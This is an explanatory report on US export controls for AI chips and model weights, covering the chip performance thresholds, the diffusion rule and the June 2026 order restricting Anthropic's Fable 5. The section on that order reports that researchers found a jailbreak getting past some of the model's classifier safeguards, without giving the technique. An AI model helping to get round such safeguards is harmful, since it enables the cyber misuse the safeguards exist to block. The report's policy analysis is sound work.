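Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. The rule could also cover a chip with a TPP above 1,600 if its density reached 3.2, but Nvidia used the full-sized H100 chip and cut its speed by about 85%, which lowered the density to 2.9. Two smaller chips for China also fell outside the rule. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, below the rule's lowest TPP threshold.

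The 2023 tests did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce either. The H20 has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, and that memory is faster. It also has the full 900 GB/s links that the A800 and H800 lacked.

### Training a model and running one

How much memory matters depends on whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once. It reads each part of the model from memory and then uses it for thousands of calculations, so the speed of its arithmetic usually limits the speed of training. At rated arithmetic speeds, a developer would need 6.7 H20s to match one H100.

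During inference, a model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much 48 times a second, and an H20 can read it 57 times. So the H20 can generate text for a single user about a fifth faster than the H100, even though it can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second.

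The H20's advantage can disappear when it serves more users at once. A chip can generate many replies together and use each reading of the model for all of them, so more replies require more arithmetic but no more reading of the model. With short replies, the H20 in this example stays ahead of the H100 until it is generating about 44 at a time. A company that answers many brief questions would still prefer the H100.

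Long replies make a chip's memory more important. To write each token, the chip has to reread data stored for every earlier token, and replies to different users can't share this data. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores about a third of a megabyte per token, or about 10 gigabytes for a reply of 30,000 tokens. At that length, the H20 takes about 2.5 thousandths of a second to read the data and roughly one thousandth to do the arithmetic for the next token, so memory speed is the limit however many users there are. The H20 also has room for two such replies beside the 70-gigabyte model, while the H100 has room for one. Some newer models, including DeepSeek's, store far less per token, which reduces the H20's advantage.

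Replies of that length were unusual when BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds. BIS described the change as a way to make sure it controlled chips for AI training. Eleven months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Such models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning for one answer. Developers also train them by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so much of the training consists of generating text. Chips that are good at inference therefore became useful for building models as well as running them.

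A shortage of training compute limits how capable a model a developer can build, while a shortage of inference compute limits how many copies of the model it can run and how much computation each can use on a problem. The 2023 rule did much more to limit training compute than inference compute.

Memory was also becoming scarcer relative to computing speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory each took more than three years to double. A test that counts only arithmetic therefore measures the part of a chip that improves fastest, which may not be the part that limits a developer.

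BIS eventually made memory speed part of the test. To qualify for the easier review policy of January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 is well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

### December 2024: memory, tools and more companies

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese chip designers such as Huawei need.

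The test for HBM again divides speed by size, and a stack needs a licence if it moves more than 2 GB/s for each square millimetre of its area. A typical stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves about 819 GB/s and has an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to about 7 GB/s per square millimetre. Every type of HBM in production exceeded the threshold, so in practice BIS controlled all of it.

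The HBM control had a large exception for memory already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function was processing. A Chinese company could no longer freely buy HBM to put beside a Huawei processor, but it could still buy 96 gigabytes of it inside an H20. BIS had made it harder for China to build its own inference chips while leaving a good American one on sale. This makes sense if the aim was to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips, but not if it was to limit what they could run.

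The package covered more than HBM. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones, covering memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. Alston & Bird (2024) describe controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program or machine after delivery. Without these controls, a supplier could have withheld new software from a Chinese factory but still renewed the factory's access to software it already had.

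BIS also added 140 parties to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. It restricted foreign-made goods as well for 16 of these parties, nine new and seven already listed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The new foreign direct product rules covered chipmaking machines built abroad with American technology, but BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own export controls.

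### January 2025: asking the factory to count transistors

All these thresholds depend on someone in the supply chain knowing what a chip can do and who wants it. A case that emerged in October 2024 showed how badly this can fail. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found silicon made by TSMC. Huawei had not been able to order such chips legally since 2020. TSMC had produced a matching design for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and then stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

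A contract chip factory, or foundry, works from a customer's design files. It may not know how fast the finished chip will run, because that depends partly on how the customer sets it up and because another company may later join several pieces of silicon in one package. A dishonest customer can also describe an AI processor as something else.

Since the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, a foundry must presume, unless there is good reason to think otherwise, that any processor at the 14-nanometre generation or better is a 3A090.a chip, which it cannot send to China without a licence. In an April 2026 notice, BIS (2026) refers to three ways to overcome this presumption. It can be overcome if the designer is a company that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised, if the foundry confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if a packaging company that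 BIS has approved confirms this.

Transistor count is a crude measure of a chip's speed, but a factory can check it without relying on the customer's word. The threshold is well below the count of the best AI processors, such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The rule also allows higher counts in later years for chips without HBM, because ordinary processors keep gaining transistors.

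In its official summary, BIS described the rule as a response to public requests for more guidance on due diligence. BIS did not mention Huawei in the summary, but it put Sophgo on the Entity List at the same time, and the new procedure closes the gap that the Sophgo orders had exposed. The list of trusted designers is the weak point, because companies can count as authorised for 180 days after applying, before BIS has approved them. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for using this route to the end of the year.

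### What the thresholds measure

The thresholds measure a chip's usefulness for AI in general. They are a poor guide to its usefulness for the nuclear work that BIS stressed in 2022, because simulating warheads mostly takes 64-bit arithmetic. The A100 does 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which would give it a TPP of 1,248, and the H100 would get 4,288. Both chips reach the 4,800 threshold only because of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. BIS blocked the H800 in 2023 even though Nvidia had cut its 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations a second, which made it close to useless for such simulations.

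The rules don't measure dangerous capability either. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same whether its owner trains a model to predict how proteins fold or to find weaknesses in a power grid, and whether or not anyone tests the model for safety.

BIS had a fair argument for choosing a general measure. It can't inspect a buyer's intentions, and a buyer can change its mind or resell the chip. But every exporter can check a chip's datasheet before the sale and get the same answer. A company that trains a model to write software also gives it some of the skills needed to attack software, and nobody knows how to build a chip that allows one and prevents the other. If dangerous capabilities come with general capability, limiting general capability limits them too. By October 2024, BIS was making this connection itself, warning in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*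 (2024) that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One objection is that this blocks much harmless work but leaves many weapons unaffected. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that China's military systems mainly use older chips made in China. BIS accepted that some weapons might not need advanced chips, but replied that the most advanced weapons need them, and so do the supercomputers that help to design those weapons. That answer is reasonable for hypersonic missiles, but it doesn't explain why a hospital in Shanghai should need a licence for an A100. The only explanation for that is that BIS could not be sure the chip would stay in the hospital.

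Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Ansari criticises the EU's threshold for training runs on these grounds, because a model that was exceptional when legislators chose the number soon becomes ordinary. A fixed limit on chips gets stricter as the best chips move further above it. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between the best controlled chip and the best uncontrolled one at 23.6 times, and calculate that the 2026 change could cut it to 3.54. That fall matches the step from an H20 to an H200. The H200 still needs a licence, so the gap narrows for Chinese buyers only if BIS approves the sales. A fixed limit also covers more everyday products over time, as happened with gaming cards.

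The more serious problem is that the thresholds apply to each chip separately, while a model's capability depends on how many chips its developer has, how long they run and how good the methods are. Anyone with enough H20s could do what an H100 owner does, though it would cost more and take more electricity and engineering. The 2023 rule did not limit how many H20s a buyer could have.

How much this matters depends on the model. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, about 200,000 H20s would take a little over three months to reach the general threshold, and about 200 would reach the biological one in the same time.

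## Did export control ever become a safety rule for AI models?

The US government has tried twice to apply export controls to AI models themselves, and neither attempt lasted. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, and he lifted the order 18 days later. The June order came closer to a safety rule than the chip controls had, because officials were reacting to what a particular model could do. But the regulation they relied on was about foreign military intelligence and was poorly suited to the problem.

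### Three groups of countries

Before 2025, companies could sell AI chips to most countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for every destination but relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer was based. The bureau issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office.

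The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there after signing a one-time certification. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, still faced the presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, formed a middle group, and each got a quota.

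For Poland, BIS would have presumed approval until the chips it had licensed to the country from 2025 to 2027 reached a combined TPP of 790 million, and would have refused after that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota would have covered about 49,900 of them. It would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Poland could have got up to twice this quota by giving the US government formal assurances.

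Even the basic quota allowed a lot of computing power. If Poland had used all 49,900 H100s to train one model at 40% of their rated speed, it would have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. Few if any models had used that much by January 2025. The quota would have become more restrictive later, as frontier training runs grew.

It also left out chips that arrived by other routes. The table converts the rule's main limits into H100s.

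| Who could receive chips | Limit (total TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, in small orders without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| A middle-group country, under ordinary licences | 790 million for 2025–27 | 49,900 |
| The same country after giving assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| A trusted national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
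| A trusted national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A trusted operator (a "validated end user" in the rule) was a data-centre company that BIS had vetted. A Polish company could qualify for Poland if the American and Polish governments had reached an arrangement. Companies from the favoured group could qualify for every country not under embargo. They had no fixed quota, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power inside the favoured group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

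Under these limits, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the country's whole quota. So the quota mainly limited companies that BIS had not vetted.

### Data-centre security and model weights

Trusted status required server rooms without windows, and either guards patrolling around the clock or intruder detection with a 15-minute response time. An outside assessor had to certify the computer security every year. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access to the building, and BIS told them to exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services.

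Some conditions were meant to stop people from stealing models. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to copy out the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface, such as one that takes prompts and returns answers.

The licence requirement for weights, classified as 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Developers estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it reads in training, then by six, because training takes about six additions and multiplications per parameter for each token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens:

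6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is less than half of the threshold, so the control would not have covered the model even if Meta had kept it closed.

A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with exceptions for the favoured group. BIS would presume denial if the recipient was based outside that group. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights made abroad, so if a company in Dubai trained a model of this size on Nvidia chips, US law covered the weights even if no American had worked on them. BIS also told cloud companies to treat a request for help training such a model as a warning sign if the customer was based outside the favoured group.

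The control had two large exemptions: open-weight models of any size, and closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. Each stronger open-weight release could therefore have raised the threshold for closed models.

Those exemptions make sense if the aim is to keep a secret, since there is no point in guarding something an adversary can download. They make much less sense if the model itself is the worry, because the control would have covered fewer models as dangerous capabilities spread. BIS wrote that none of its security conditions should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American laboratory that could not get a licence to send its weights to a bank in Warsaw could still have posted them online.

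### How much of the diffusion rule was about danger?

Officials cited misuse as a reason for the controls. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could enable "the development of weapons of mass destruction" and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The same passage gave another aim, ensuring that "U.S. technology undergirds global AI use".

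The control on model weights and the precautions against theft were a narrow kind of risk policy. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, so securing the weights reduces the danger of misuse. But the rule did not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or check that they followed their operators' instructions. It also did not stop trusted operators from giving foreign customers access to models over the internet, or limit which models laboratories could train and deploy within the United States.

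Other parts look like market control. To qualify as trusted, an operator had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain. The networking equipment might leak data, so there is a security case for removing it. The case against the chips is weaker, and banning them would have reserved the trusted data centres for Nvidia and its non-Chinese rivals. The requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States also did more for America's share of the industry than for safety.

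The quotas are harder to classify. They would have limited the number of chips that smugglers could divert to China through third countries. They would also have kept most frontier training in a few friendly countries whose governments could have regulated it, which someone worried about AI catastrophe might value. But the rule did not require those governments to regulate anything in return for their better access, which suggests that safety regulation was not the purpose. Most of the rule dealt with where chips would go and who would own them.

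### Objections, replies and rescission

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted it in secret and said it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted that it would hand most of the world's chip market to Chinese suppliers. The rule put 17 EU members in the middle group, though the European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, also protested.

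Oracle's objection had a decent answer, at least in 2025. Huawei could not make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export, so a Polish buyer who ran out of quota would probably have rented from an American cloud company. That answer weakens as Chinese production grows. The burden on ordinary buyers also looked small, since few universities or hospitals want more than 1,700 H100s a year. The European objection was stronger, because it is hard to see why chips in Portugal were more likely to end up in China than chips in Spain.

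Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the rule's quotas but keep its security standards. Anthropic supported the rule, although it might have needed licences for its own model weights. It also wanted to lower the limit on small orders because it thought smugglers could exploit them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the agency said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

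The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

By 2026, the control on model weights would have missed many of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

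### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker.

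Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that the company failed to respond seriously.

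Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

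Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the shutdown the "net effect" of the order and objects to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow bypass.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement for access to Mythos 5 by a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. By 30 June, Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic kept working with the government to decide which other partners should get Mythos 5.

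To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised to let the government test its most capable new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

### Is using a model an export?

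Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS privately tell a company it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries.

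The letter did cite that risk, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The order also went much further than its legal ground. A risk from Chinese or Russian spies does not obviously justify cutting off ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

A more basic question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. A user abroad sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its supporters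 thought BIS lacked that power.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export under the law. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce's best argument is that access to a model can amount to a release because it allows distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

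The essay argues that ordinary software is a closer comparison. Companies don't need a licence for release to give foreigners in America a finished program, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing a program count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for an AI model.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might work for particular answers, but in his letter Lutnick named two whole models and did not say which controlled items they would help anyone develop.

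Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Was the model the real concern?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, carries out the government's assessments of frontier models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

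It is less clear whether the bypass was dangerous. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw in only one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including some of Anthropic's own older and smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order removed a capability that attackers could get elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

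The government may have had information it didn't publish. It may also have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what the next bypass would unlock, since the model behind the safeguards was much more capable than its rivals. That would be a reasonable reason for caution, but the order then needed a test for when the safeguards were good enough, and Commerce had not published one.

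Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the Commerce Department on this point. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what criteria would determine when the public regained access to Fable 5.

Officials seem to have been worried about a whole class of models with strong cyber capabilities, not only Anthropic's. On 26 June OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain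 risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had no such dispute, so its treatment is evidence against a grudge as the reason for the restrictions on Anthropic.

The chip thresholds take no account of what a model can do, whereas the June order responded to a reported failure in one model's safeguards, and the government relented after the developer improved them. Lutnick described the outcome much as a safety regulator might describe a product recall, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

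The order also restricted an American developer, which the 2022 chip rules had not done. It reached a model that might have fallen below the diffusion rule's threshold, because Lutnick named the models and so did not have to count their training operations. It also covered use over the internet, which the diffusion rule had mostly not restricted.

As a safety measure, though, the order was incomplete because it did not stop US citizens from using the jailbreak, and they could do as much harm with it as foreigners could. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for every US citizen with the bypass still open. The order protected the public from American misuse only because the company could not do this. It also did nothing about loss of control, since Anthropic could go on training the model and running it internally with its American staff.

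Export control has since become an implied threat to developers who stay out of a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had directed agencies to set up a process through which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next laboratory take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance whether its models met them.

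## Why did Washington allow H20 and H200 sales, then tighten again?

The Trump administration allowed the sales because it wanted concessions from China in trade talks and a share of the revenue, and because some officials thought China was safer as a customer than as a competitor. It tightened the rules in 2026, after reports that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through Southeast Asia and a scandal at Nvidia that turned both parties in Congress against the sales. Officials cited trade, market share and Chinese power as their reasons. A few people outside government cited the danger of AI itself, and their opponents used that against them.

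### The H20, stopped and restarted

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 export rules, but on 9 April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Officials said they worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s, and few buyers outside China wanted them, so it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

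The halt lasted three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, justified the sales as part of a bargain in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

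The two reasons are in some tension. If selling the H20 was good for the United States, it did not need magnets from China in return. But it could have asked for them even if it would have allowed the sales anyway, so it is hard to tell how much Lutnick's second reason mattered.

A group of former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick to object. They argued that the H20 was far from obsolete because it was very good at inference. The chip's fast memory supports their argument, at least for some workloads.

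In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. AMD agreed to pay the same share of revenue from its own China chip.

The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the arrangement into any regulation. The 15% payment to the US Treasury also did nothing to reduce the risk that officials had cited in April, that the chips could be used in supercomputers. Nvidia sold few H20s under the deal, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

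### From the H20 to the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had told Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, that the United States would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The government would take 25% of the sales. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin chips due to follow them. The same day, the Justice Department announced a criminal case against people accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

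The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. The ratio of their total processing performance (TPP) gives the difference in arithmetic speed:

15,824 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

A buyer would need about 670,000 H20s to do as much arithmetic per second as 100,000 H200s. The H200's memory is only a fifth faster than the H20's, so the gain is much smaller when generating replies for one user at a time. The December decision therefore mainly gave Chinese developers better chips for training.

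Officials reportedly justified the sales by pointing to Huawei, which had begun selling a system of 384 linked AI processors that could rival Nvidia's best systems, though it used far more electricity. If China could already buy equivalent machines at home, an American ban would cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. But the argument depends on how many machines Huawei can make, and the administration's own estimate was low. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

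BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. In the Federal Register (2026), it briefly justified the change as necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but didn't explain how selling China faster chips would do that. BIS said more about the conditions, which include the performance limits, the cap at half of American shipments, the testing in US laboratories and the checks on customers. These were partly intended to stop China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply.

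The cap applies separately to each model of chip, so sales of H200s don't reduce the number of chips AMD may sell. It also doesn't limit how much of the total one Chinese company can buy. The cap would have kept China from getting most of the world's H200s, but one laboratory could still have built a very large cluster.

Exporters had to rule out weapons uses, but they did not have to find out what models the buyer would train or whether it would test them for dangerous capabilities. The ban on passing model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's approval could have affected open-weight models almost by accident, because it also covers customers who rent the chips. Read literally, it means that a Chinese laboratory renting H200s would need BIS's approval to publish its model. Many Chinese laboratories routinely publish their models.

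Trump imposed the 25% charge separately, the day before the BIS rule, as an import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, that enter the United States and then leave again. The BIS rule requires chips made in Taiwan to enter the country for testing, which BIS presented as a check on quality. This lets the government tax the chips on the way in and avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

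Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China in one quarter before it stopped. If those were all H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, able to do as many calculations per second as about 535,000 H20s.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made the main case for selling. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. The two men argued that without those chips, Chinese developers would have to write for Huawei's platform instead. They would fix its faults and build its tools, which would make Huawei's chips easier to sell in other countries. Sacks added that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the revenue to compete abroad.

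In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and, as evidence, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He still held the same general view in December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

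Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong. The software part is sound but limited. Developers find it hard to leave CUDA, and a platform improves when more people use it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former National Security Advisor, argued that the policy gave away America's advantage because China's main problem in AI was a shortage of computing power, and Trump was solving it. His objection is strongest while the shortage lasts. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's total computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, American sales would start to displace Huawei's, and Sacks would have a better case.

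China could also avoid becoming dependent on American chips. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and it could tell them to refuse American ones whatever Washington allowed. Even if China did come to rely on Nvidia, America's leverage would be uncertain, because carrying out a threat to cut off sales would create the protected market for Huawei that Huang and Sacks warned against.

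Analysts at the Brookings Institution argue that the answer depends on how near superintelligence is, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. If it is two or three years away, chips delivered in 2026 could help determine who builds it first, and it hardly matters which company will lead the Indonesian chip market in 2035. Huawei would not have time to catch up. The laboratory head who told Sebastian Mallaby that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years was reasoning this way.

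If superintelligence is instead decades away or will never come, selling older chips to slow China's chip industry looks sensible. The H200s sold in 2026 will be obsolete for frontier training by the early 2030s, while a Chinese chip industry that grew under American controls would still exist, so market share would matter a great deal in that case.

The two sides disagreed about timing. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models were clustering at similar levels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected extremely powerful AI within a few years and wanted no sales at all. Each man's policy follows fairly well from his forecast, so arguments about CUDA were unlikely to change either man's mind.

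### Who argued from AI risk?

Amodei was the most prominent person to connect chip sales with the danger of AI. At Davos in January 2026, he compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. In an essay published that month, he also argued on safety grounds that denying chips to autocracies would delay them by a few years, time that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. This argument works only if American developers would use the time that way. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers for customers and with all other buyers for chips.

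Most other supporters of tighter controls talked about competition. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, did so. Rocco's statement for the group on three chip bills, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, praises them for "protecting America's competitive edge in AI". The group may have chosen the argument most likely to win Republican votes. Three conservative organisations that lobbied for the same bills, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, called dominance in AI chips "a national and economic security imperative" in a letter reported by Semafor.

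People worried about AI also funded the push for export controls. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports chip export controls and transparency rules for AI developers.

Opponents of chip restrictions were often more eager than supporters to bring up catastrophe. In September 2025 Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia said that the earlier AI diffusion rule had rested on "doomer science fiction" and that Congress should not revive it. The bill was mainly about which buyers got chips first and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which wanted more chips, reportedly backed it.

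The following January, a social media post claimed that opponents of Trump and former staff of Obama and Biden were behind another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and that Anthropic had hired such people to push it. Sacks replied, "Correct." A House committee with a Republican majority passed the bill almost unanimously that week, so the accusation did not sway the committee.

Huang also appealed to safety in December 2026, though for a different purpose. He told the senators that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety and security. This argument also suited Nvidia, because open-weight models run on chips that anyone can buy.

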